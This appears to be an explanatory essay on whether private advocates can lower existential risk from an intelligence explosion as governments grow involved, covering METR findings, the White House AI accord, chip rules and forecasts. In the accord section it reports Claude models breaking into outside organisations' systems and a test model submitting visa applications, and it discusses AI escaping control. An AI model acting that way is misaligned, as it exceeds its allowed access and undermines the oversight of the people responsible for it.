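# Can private advocates reduce existential risk from an intelligence explosion once large states are involved?

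## Why did anyone think a small group could matter?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described and named the idea in 1965. He expected that machines clever enough to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. People who worry about an intelligence explosion usually call it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They fear that systems much more capable than people would pursue goals nobody intended, and that nobody could stop them.

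Private advocates are people and groups outside government who try to change how companies and states build or govern AI, but who do not build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) themselves. They include campaign groups, donors and people who write to senators. Their leverage is how much their effort changes the expected level of risk. Some early writers on the intelligence explosion thought a small private group might decide the whole outcome, and governments hardly figured in their argument. State involvement, meaning any government role in advanced AI from buying and regulating it to directing or owning its development, puts that argument in doubt.

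### How far AI already does the improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half of the time. METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months, and a November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Models' judgement lags behind these abilities. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at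 scoring philosophical arguments. These weak results matter because choosing what to research next probably has more in common with those tasks than with fixing code.

METR researchers also spent about eleven weeks studying internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and interviewing its staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier and credited much of the gain to AI itself, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check it, and people at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

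Five days later, Anthropic announced in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. Zinner (2026) explained in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic based the decision on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

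None of this is an intelligence explosion yet. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes the feedback loop that an explosion would need. More capable models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort and so produces more capable models. The loop would have to speed up over time even with a fixed stock of computing hardware. Davidson took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research fully, but only as moderate evidence for an explosion, because researchers need computing power for experiments and a shortage could still slow them later. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but said of an AI that designs its own successor unaided, "We are not there yet".

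### One group, a majority, or everybody

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. Its founders meant to build the first "Friendly" AI themselves, one whose goals would stay good for humanity through every round of self-improvement. The reasoning behind such a plan is clearest in Yudkowsky's chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), where he sorted proposals for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate.

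Some proposals need everyone to cooperate, so a single defector or small group can wreck them. Yudkowsky called these unworkable and noted that people propose them anyway. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some existing body to act, such as a legislature, a country's electorate or the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to get a specific task done.

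Yudkowsky thought local strategies the most plausible in ordinary circumstances because they are easier to carry out. Changing world politics is possible, but raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, is vastly easier. A majoritarian strategy takes decades. Its supporters have to build a movement from nothing, make it a recognised force in public policy and then defeat the factions that oppose it. They also need luck and a public already willing to listen, and some of the decisive events will be outside their control. Yudkowsky advised anyone unwilling to give a whole life to such a campaign not to bother, and added that one life would not be enough either. He also warned that history books dwell on the movements that had an impact, while the vast majority came to nothing, so the abolitionists' success is a poor guide to a new campaign's chances.

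To show that a local strategy would work for AI, Yudkowsky needed both the cost argument and what he called a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. One candidate threshold is the point at which each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to one more. If the average is 0.9994, the chain dies out after about 1,700 improvements (1 divided by 1 − 0.9994), but if it is 1.0006, the chain can grow without limit. A project that crosses this threshold slightly before its rivals could leave them far behind. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, the winner gains advanced nanotechnology six hours before the runner-up and uses that time to disable its rival.

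The case for a small group also assumes that the first AI past the threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and can stop any hostile AI from arising or doing harm if it is Friendly. Someone then has to solve the problem only once and in one place, but on the first attempt and before anyone builds an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky considered this extremely difficult. He still favoured preparing for a sudden jump, because a design that stays safe through one should also stay safe through slow growth, and the reverse does not hold. He thought sharp jumps likely, but acknowledged that he had no precise theory to calculate from.

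Most of what advocates do falls into the harder categories of Yudkowsky's scheme. He classed slowing down a dangerous technology as a difficult majoritarian strategy, and said that halting one tends to need unanimity. In his account, whether a majority is enough depends on whether a single defector can cause a global catastrophe, and no campaign can change that. His local group was also a group of builders, so advocates could give it money or recruits, but the builders would make the decisions. Advocates can still contribute to a local strategy by funding safety research, since Yudkowsky counted speeding up a desirable technology as a local task.

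### What a large state can do to a private project

For the local plan to succeed, the group must gather enough money and talent, keep its freedom to work, finish first, and still be in charge when it finishes.

A state can outspend the group, leaving it without the time it needed for careful safety work. It can secretly overtake the group, which then wrongly believes it is ahead. It can also forbid the work, or wait until the system nearly works and absorb the project, so that the AI's designers no longer choose what it is for. This last possibility is the hardest for the local plan to handle, because the group's technical success makes it more likely.

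Money had become a problem for small groups even before any government spent a dollar. Yudkowsky's hundred million illustrated what a determined group might raise, not what AI would cost, but it is still far less than Anthropic sought in its November 2026 filing. The company proposed to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, raising $56 billion to $63 billion for itself before expenses.

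Brian Tomasik, a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, made the fullest early case that governments would end up in control. His *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) argued that advanced AI threatens national security, so the armed forces of powerful countries would be very naive to leave it in private hands indefinitely. He wrote that the US military would at some point confiscate the project from Google or Facebook, unless it was already secretly ahead of them. He granted that the US government is mostly slow with computers, but he pointed to capable branches such as the National Security Agency and the defence research agency DARPA, and to the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET (the forerunner of the internet), to show what it can do when it tries. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, had also predicted that governments would out-resource any private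 company once they got serious.

Tomasik thought it reasonably likely that governments would eventually control AI development, or at least work closely with the leading company, but he saw three ways this might not happen. An AI might improve so suddenly that nobody anticipated it. Private developers might stay hidden long enough to avoid a takeover, though better government surveillance makes this less likely. Or they might move to a country where no one could seize their work, though he suspected that other states would prevent this, much as they suppress terrorism.

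Yudkowsky's local strategy makes the most sense under the sudden-jump exception, because a small group is safest from governments if it wins before they notice. By late 2026 it was hard to imagine governments not noticing, when news agencies were reporting on the acceleration and Anthropic had described its own in a securities filing. A government could still notice and react too slowly, so the exception is narrower but still possible.

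Tomasik expected states to take over, but he still suspected that private technical research like MIRI's had a higher expected value than promoting international cooperation. These views are consistent if a government project can adopt safety methods that outsiders developed earlier. He also thought a race between governments could easily be preferable to a free-for-all among a dozen private developers, who might never manage to coordinate.

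The private plan also had faults unrelated to governments. The cryptographer Wei Dai, who had argued against it as early as 2004, concluded in 2025 that it was a bad plan even given what people knew before later research showed how hard the technical problem was. A small team working quickly and in secret can't rely on its own checking. Cryptographers publish their security proofs, and their whole field has strong incentives to find errors, yet some widely used systems with such proofs turned out years later to be insecure because an assumption was wrong. The team would also have had to settle deep questions about ethics by itself, and it would have held enormous power over people who had no reason to trust it. Wei Dai thinks it was lucky that MIRI's ideas fell well short of working, because ideas that almost worked might have destroyed the world.

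One defender replied to that judgement that every available plan was bad, and that a careful team could try to solve the problem and build nothing if it failed. Another, writing partly as devil's advocate, expected a large intergovernmental project to make the same philosophical mistakes and give a few key people the same power, probably with a worse result. If that is right, state control changes who runs the project but leaves most of the danger in place.

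### Would governments cope without help?

If states were going to take over, the outcome would depend heavily on how well their leaders did. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked in 2013 whether the world's elite decision-makers would handle the creation of human-level AI well without special efforts by people like Yudkowsky. His answer was "probably not". He thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that there was a better than one-in-ten chance of no visible signal. *Elites and AI* (Muehlhauser, 2013) gathered opinions from others, though he cautioned that his sample was not representative.

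Wei Dai was among the pessimists. He expected that even if progress was steady and safety seemed to keep pace, some AI would eventually cross a threshold and escape control, and a last-minute scramble by elites would probably come too late. This view rested on a technical worry, also raised elsewhere in the debate, that rewards, punishments, trade and law may all work on an AI no cleverer than a person but fail on a much cleverer one. Leaders would then have years of reassuring experience with these methods before they failed.

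The economist James Miller worried about incentives instead. He imagined the American and Chinese militaries each choosing whether to build superhuman AI slowly, which is safer, or quickly. The United States prefers to go quickly whatever China does. If China goes slowly, the United States will probably win, and the winner controls everything. If China goes quickly, the United States would rather hurry too than let China win. China reasons the same way, so both hurry, although both would prefer that neither did. Miller thought private investors faced worse incentives. He compared them to a gambler offered a long shot on a horse, where the world ends if the horse loses. The gambler bets everything, because if the horse loses, his money would be worthless anyway. The comparison works best for an investor too small to affect whether the race takes place. Robin Hanson, another economist, called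 Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, though Muehlhauser noted that Hanson gave no reasons.

Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, gave a better reply to Miller in the same collection. She observed that Germany would have benefited from getting the atomic bomb first, whereas nobody benefits from an AI that kills everyone. Miller's race depends on each side believing it has a fair chance of building an AI that obeys. Leaders have less reason to hurry the more firmly they believe that haste will kill them too, and advocates can try to strengthen that belief.

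Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, expected elites to do about as well as human limits allow. States had built more than ten thousand nuclear weapons and used two. Leaders would have reason to prevent an AI catastrophe even if they didn't care about the distant future, because it would kill them too. He also thought that powerful people tend to be unusually rational and that information about the danger was becoming easier to find. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, relied more on the order of events. He expected it to become clear, perhaps years ahead, that human-level AI was coming, and he expected governments and researchers to grow more concerned as it did. Developers would face slightly easier control problems with slightly smaller stakes before each hard one, and would have commercial reasons to solve them, though he too listed things that could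 go wrong.

Christiano and Wei Dai agree that practice on weaker systems will come first, but they disagree about whether it teaches the right lessons, and nothing that happened by the end of 2026 settles that. The optimists have done well on warning signs, since the acceleration is public and measured in some detail. The record on incentives looks closer to what Miller expected. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Within two months METR found that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as a year before, as Chan and Huamani reported. This is weak evidence because his call came in the middle of METR's study, but a developer that wants everyone to slow down while it is still speeding up fits Miller's view.

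Advocates matter most when leaders could handle the problem but are not on course to do so. If either side of the debate were entirely right, advocates might have little to contribute. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe would be 2% without any advocacy. Even the best campaign could then lower it by only two percentage points, and most of its work would be unnecessary. Suppose instead that the chance is 50% and nothing outsiders do will move the people in charge. Advocacy then couldn't reduce the risk at all, despite the enormous need. Sinick's hopeful forecast already depends partly on advocates, because he expected leaders to respond to information about the danger, and in 2013 much of that information came from people outside government.

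## How deeply are governments involved in advanced AI?

Tomasik expected the US military to confiscate a leading AI project at some point. By December 2026 it had not publicly done so, and private companies still built the most capable systems. But governments bought AI systems, restricted the chips that run them, tested some models before release and ordered executives to testify. Five steps help measure how far state involvement has gone.

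| Step | What a government can do to a company | What changes for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Offer money, set contract terms and take its business elsewhere | They can read public contracts but not classified ones |
| Regulator | License, forbid, investigate and fine | They can comment on rules, lobby and sue |
| Partner | Test models early and agree standards in private | They need an invitation to take part |
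| Director | Decide when training starts and stops, and who uses the result | They must persuade officials, who can make the work secret |
| Owner | Appoint the managers and choose what the system is for | Pressure from customers and investors stops working |

A government can have several levels of involvement at once, and it can skip a level. The largest change is from partner to director, because a company can refuse a partner's request to stop a training run.

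### Three governments on the scale

The US government buys advanced AI, regulates it and increasingly partners with the companies that develop it. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In September 2026 President Trump unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered portal to federal services, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that required developers to share safety test results. Seventeen months later he signed an order creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Some members of Congress want much stricter measures, up to a ban on superintelligence, but no such bill has become law.

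Britain works with AI developers as a partner but has few binding powers of its own over AI. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models under voluntary arrangements with developers. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. He hopes to set out those principles in a "Manchester Compact". Britain would also struggle to become more deeply involved because American companies own the leading developers, including London-based Google DeepMind.

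China goes further than either. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before releasing to the public any generative AI that could sway opinion. The state also exerts control less formally. In 2021 Reuters reported that a state-backed firm had taken a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, and an official joined the subsidiary's board. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. This puts China somewhere between partner and director. But its best models still come from competing companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and there is no public evidence that officials decide when those companies start or stop training.

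### The White House Accord

The clearest American example of partnership is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Trump told federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name is misleading. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

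They made four commitments:

1. Each company will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into outside systems.
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls too.
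4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the teams and auditors and make sure the company acts on them.

The concern about break-ins arose because Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now the accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that he saw "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

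The idea seems to have come from the industry. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, a report for the news outlet Semafor, traced it to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Zuckerberg later discussed principles with Huang and sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support. Politico confirmed the story with five people familiar with the White House meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft were at the lunch where the executives agreed the accord, but neither company signed.

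Partnership gives a government and companies influence over each other. The president signed the accord, which was Zuckerberg's idea, about a week after that dinner, and the companies it is supposed to restrain helped write its terms. Few private advocates have that kind of access.

The accord had no timetable until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The White House says the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Nobody has set a date for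 the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had found anything.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which is called the Super Intelligence Force. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks and other incidents. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the group first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Its leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group had until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, and that it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

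### Licences and subpoenas

The government uses compulsion more readily when the target is China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, because Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad from chips they couldn't legally import. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

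Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Linked data centres are counted as one. Data centres that already provide such customers with computing power above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American companies.

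The rule's restrictions took effect on 19 November, before the public could comment on them. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. The rule also loosened controls in one respect by scrapping most of a January 2025 regulation, including a category for controlling exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. None of this slows American companies that train their models in the United States.

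The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can investigate those companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

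The FTC can investigate AI companies without a new AI law, and its chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Companies may therefore feel pressure to follow the accord even though it is voluntary, but none has yet tested this by ignoring it.

### Control without ownership

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the think tank Convergence Analysis predicted a pattern like this in 2024 and called it soft nationalisation. In soft nationalisation, a government gains increasing control over private AI companies through contracts, rules and pressure, without owning them. Cheng and Katzke reasoned that American companies lead the field, that advanced AI will affect the balance of power, and that the US government treats any threat to its military and technological lead as unacceptable. They therefore expected the government to keep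 tightening control as the stakes became clearer. They listed thirteen groups of measures it might use, including monitoring companies more closely, vetting their customers, restricting their research and limiting where their staff can work.

Cheng and Katzke thought the American government was unlikely to gather the country's AI researchers into one centralised project like the Manhattan Project, although many people had expected it to. The atomic bomb had no trillion-dollar private industry around it, whereas Google, Microsoft and Meta have built their long-term plans around AI. Seizing their AI divisions would wreck those plans, provoke enormous legal and political resistance and go against a long American preference for private competition. It might also be unnecessary, because a government that cares mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and keeping technology from China can control those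 areas and leave the rest of the business alone.

One critic replied that these obstacles matter only while officials see AI as an ordinary technology. If the government became very worried about superintelligence, the critic argued, it would get around the legal and economic problems, and the result would be full nationalisation or something practically the same. Cheng and Katzke conceded that this could eventually happen, but expected officials to take several years to become that worried and to try milder measures first.

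Events up to December 2026 fit their account of the early stages fairly well. The chip rule, the incident reports and the subpoenas all increase government control without the government buying a company. They also thought Washington would not slow frontier AI without an international agreement that included China, and so far it hasn't. The critic's objection remains open because the government has not yet been frightened enough to test it. Their model fits the accord less well, since a company head drafted the terms for the government's supervision of him.

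### The odds of a government project

Cheng and Katzke attached no probabilities to their scenarios. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study from about May 2025, gives some. Its organisers held a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, some of whom had worked for the Defense Department or the CIA. They asked about the first AI that speeds up research on algorithms tenfold, so that a leading team using it would achieve in one week what would otherwise take ten. Participants were asked how likely it is that a government-led project builds this system, assuming that someone in the United States does so by the end of 2035.

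Development counted as government-led only if officials decided whether and when it started and stopped, and the government acquired the finished model to use as it saw fit. If a president could halt a company's training run but the government never received the model, the development would not qualify.

Participants wrote their estimates and reasons on their own, then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms. They looked at data on 35 past American innovations, discussed their disagreements and gave final answers. They did not have to agree. The experts' median estimate was 40% and the forecasters' was 28%, for an average of 34%. That 34% breaks down into five routes.

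| Route | Average estimate | A reason participants gave for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The government coordinates several labs | 14% | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One company builds it under a voluntary contract | 9% | Officials won't want to pick a winner |
| A government lab builds it from start to finish | 4% | Government labs are far behind in talent and computing power |
| The government takes over a company's project midway | 4% | The public and lobbyists would object |
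| The government forces one company to build it | 3% | Companies are already trying to |

If there were such a project, participants saw a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. Multiplying the averages gives roughly a 16% chance that such a project would both exist and be under military or intelligence control.

The historical data suggested higher odds: the government had led 78% of the very expensive projects and 57% of the technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, though only 23% of past AI breakthroughs. Weighting all five categories of innovation equally gave 59%. Eight participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but most moved only slightly. With eleven participants and an average 90% interval from 11% to 61%, the study is better evidence of how unsure informed people were than of any exact figure. The 34% estimate also understates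 the chance of heavy state control, because it excludes cases where a government takes a model after a company has finished it, which three participants thought more likely.

Nothing made public since then meets the study's definition. Four participants expected the government to prefer a supporting role, and Trump's enthusiasm for self-policing supports their view so far. Four also argued that a slow-moving government might not organise a project in time if the system arrived within a few years. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic strengthens that argument, though METR measured something different from the study's tenfold threshold. For a system that arrives in the next year or two, a figure below 34% now seems reasonable. A crisis could change this quickly. Five participants said the government would be more likely to compel a company if a military adversary developed very advanced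 AI.

### What the public record leaves out

All of this is based on what governments and companies disclose. A secret American project to overtake the leading companies would be hard to hide for long, because it would need vast numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and many well-known researchers. Smaller arrangements are much easier to hide. An intelligence agency could adapt a commercial model under a classified contract, or a few officials could visit a company and ask to follow its progress informally. The company would find it hard to refuse if the officials could threaten to use export laws. The US government may therefore already be closer to directing some companies than is publicly known.

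China's internal decisions are even harder to see. Its regulators publish their rules, but outsiders don't know what party leaders say in their debates about how fast to push AI, how much those leaders fear losing control of it, or what officials tell companies in private. If Beijing ordered its leading developers to pool their chips and researchers, foreigners might not notice until the companies stopped releasing models.

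## Does state involvement weaken or strengthen outside advocates?

State involvement makes it harder for advocates to influence decisions, because many more people try to influence a government than a company, and a government can hide its plans or punish its critics. But it also makes some decisions matter far more, because a government can affect every model that companies build on its territory, not just one company's models.

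American intelligence analysts take a mixed view of outsiders' influence in general. In the National Intelligence Council memorandum *Non-State Actors Playing Greater Roles in Governance and International Affairs* (2023), which the government released in 2024, they judged that groups outside national governments have gained influence since the Cold War and will probably gain more. Such groups can specialise and adapt faster than state institutions. One example was Bellingcat, a Dutch collective with about 18 professional staff, which investigates subjects only state agencies once had the resources to pursue. The analysts also thought that weak or missing AI standards would give outsiders wide latitude to influence the rules.

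The analysts did not expect these groups to overtake states. Each group's influence tends to be narrow, and competing governments are unlikely to give up much control. States also sometimes push back. The analysts noted reports that Russian prosecutors were forcing Greenpeace's Russian branch to close. Their category included multinational companies, drug cartels and celebrities as well as charities, so the category's overall rise is weak evidence about a campaign group with ten staff. Rivalry between governments is more directly relevant to AI, because competition with China is one of Washington's main reasons for getting involved.

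### How advocates lose influence

Outside advocates face more competition for influence when the government becomes a customer. Once AI contracts are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the companies that want them, their suppliers and the armed services that use the products all have reasons to lobby the same officials. An advocate who was once among a few dozen people arguing with a company's founders now competes with whole lobbying departments. This dilution of influence lowers each advocate's chance of success but doesn't make the cause hopeless, since some of the newcomers may want the same thing.

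Secrecy also begins when a government becomes a customer and signs classified contracts, and it becomes severe when a government directs development. To influence a decision, an advocate must know that it is coming, who will make it and roughly what the facts are. Classification can hide all three, so outsiders may argue against a policy that officials have already replaced. Companies keep secrets too, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence, but an employee who leaks a trade secret usually risks less than an official who leaks classified information.

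Security framing means presenting an issue as a threat to national survival, which justifies secrecy and exceptional measures. International relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how it works in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with standing, usually a leader or an official, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something the audience values, most often the state. If the audience accepts this, leaders can break rules that would normally bind them. Audiences ignore some genuine threats and accept some imaginary ones. The three scholars generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can argue about them.

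Security framing needs only a speaker and a receptive audience, so it can begin before a government has bought anything. It weakens advocates most once the state becomes a regulator, when officials have strong powers to use. The November chip rule, for example, took effect two months before the deadline for public comments.

People who worry about existential risk also frame AI as a security issue, with humanity as the thing in danger. This can backfire, because officials may accept that AI could decide humanity's future and conclude that their own country should get it first. A warning about AI's power is easier for a government to act on than a warning about its danger. Still, security framing can sometimes help advocates, since a frightened government may do in weeks what it would otherwise study for years.

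Race logic, the reasoning that makes both militaries hurry in Miller's example, gets stronger from the regulator step onward, when a government starts treating a rival country's progress as a reason for its own policy. Companies race too, but a government can order all the companies on its territory to slow down together, while nobody can give that order to both the United States and China. An advocate who asks for restraint therefore has to show either that the rival will slow down too or that slowing down alone does more good than harm. Race logic is less of an obstacle to measures that take little time or that a racing government wants anyway, such as protecting models from theft.

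Once a state becomes a customer, it can retaliate against advocates, and as a regulator it has more ways to do so. People it never retaliates against may also keep quiet after seeing what happened to someone else.

### What a government can do that a company can't

A government acting as a regulator can bind every company on its territory. A company that adopts an expensive safety measure alone may lose customers to rivals that don't, so it has a reason to refuse or to break its promise later. A law imposes the same expense on all of them. Advocates also no longer have to persuade each company separately, though the law doesn't bind developers in other countries.

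Democratic governments also answer to courts and voters. This helps advocates from the customer step onward, and most at the regulator step, where agencies have to explain their rules and judges can strike down arbitrary ones. Companies rarely have to justify their decisions to the public. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't remove him, whereas voters can remove a president's party. This advantage shrinks when a government classifies its reasons, and it hardly exists in China, where neither courts nor elections can overrule the party leadership.

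Only states can sign treaties. Companies could promise one another to slow down, but competition law might stop them, and their promises couldn't bind a foreign army. A government can sign a treaty at any step, but the treaty will achieve little until the government has enough power over its own companies to keep its promise, which for most purposes means being at least a regulator.

When a government directs AI development, fewer people make the decisions. An advocate might then change a whole national programme by persuading one trusted adviser instead of several chief executives. Some people who fear an intelligence explosion see another benefit, which is that fewer projects mean fewer chances for one to go badly wrong. But concentration only helps advocates who can reach the few people in charge, and it leaves fewer independent groups able to correct those people's mistakes.

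### Putting the trade-off into numbers

A simple formula shows how these effects combine:

**Expected risk reduction = R·s·c·p − b·h**

R is the total risk, s is the share of it that a decision-maker controls, and c is the fraction of that share that the decision would remove. The chance that advocacy causes the decision is p, which excludes decisions that would have happened anyway. Advocacy can also backfire, so b is the chance that it makes things worse, and h is how much risk it then adds.

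Suppose R is 10% and four companies each create a quarter of the risk. One campaign tries to persuade a single company to adopt a strict safety measure. Another seeks a national rule, which would cover 80% of the risk because the companies do some of their work abroad. These numbers are illustrative.

| Campaign | s | c | p | Risk removed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 25% | 50% | 5% | 0.0625 |
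| National rule | 80% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.02 |
| National rule with better odds | 80% | 50% | 1.6% | 0.064 |

If the company agrees, the risk falls by 1.25 percentage points (10% × 25% × 50%). If the government passes the rule, it falls by 4 points. At the initial estimates, the company campaign still has the larger expected effect because it is ten times as likely to succeed. The national campaign has the larger effect once its chance of success exceeds about 1.6%, which is the company campaign's expected reduction of 0.0625 points divided by 4. If both decisions remove the same fraction of the risk they cover, the national campaign reduces expected risk more when its chance of success is more than about 31% of the company campaign's (25 divided by 80), regardless of the total risk.

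When p is this small, the risk of backfire can easily outweigh the expected benefit. If the national campaign has a 1% chance of adding 2 points of risk, the expected harm is 0.02 points, which cancels the expected benefit. A campaigner who expects to fail 99.5% of the time should therefore consider carefully whether a failed campaign could increase risk.

State involvement changes several terms in the formula. Dilution, secrecy and race logic lower p. Race logic may also lower c, because officials will accept only weaker rules. Security framing and retaliation can raise b or h. A regulator's power over all companies raises s, and a treaty raises it further by covering projects abroad. This suggests that outsiders' leverage is often greatest at the regulator step, where the government already controls most of the risk and people can still read its proposals, sue it and vote against it. A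 director controls even more of the risk, but p may be close to zero for most outsiders.

The formula omits several things, including how rivals respond. When one company holds back, rivals may hire its researchers and serve its customers. If they replace 60% of the risk that the company removed, the company campaign is worth 0.025 points instead of 0.0625.

Decisions also affect one another. A company that has accepted a safety measure may lobby for a law that requires its competitors to do the same. If winning over the company raised the chance of the national rule by ten percentage points, the company campaign would be worth about 0.02 points more (5% × 10% × 4). But a voluntary promise could also lower that chance, since a government may cite it as a reason not to legislate.

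Dividing the risk into simple shares is misleading when the total risk is high. Suppose any of the four companies could independently cause a catastrophe, and the total risk is 90%. Each company then has about a 44% chance of causing one. Halving that chance at one company lowers the total only to about 86%, because any of the other three could still cause a catastrophe. The formula would predict a fall of more than 11 points, nearly three times the actual fall. The error is tiny when the total risk is 10%.

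The formula also doesn't include cost. A national campaign might cost twenty times as much as a company campaign, so donors should compare what each dollar achieves. In addition, p applies to the whole campaign, and one volunteer's contribution is normally a very small part of that.

### The Pentagon punishes a supplier

The best-documented test of retaliation is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those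 two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal warfare autonomously, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

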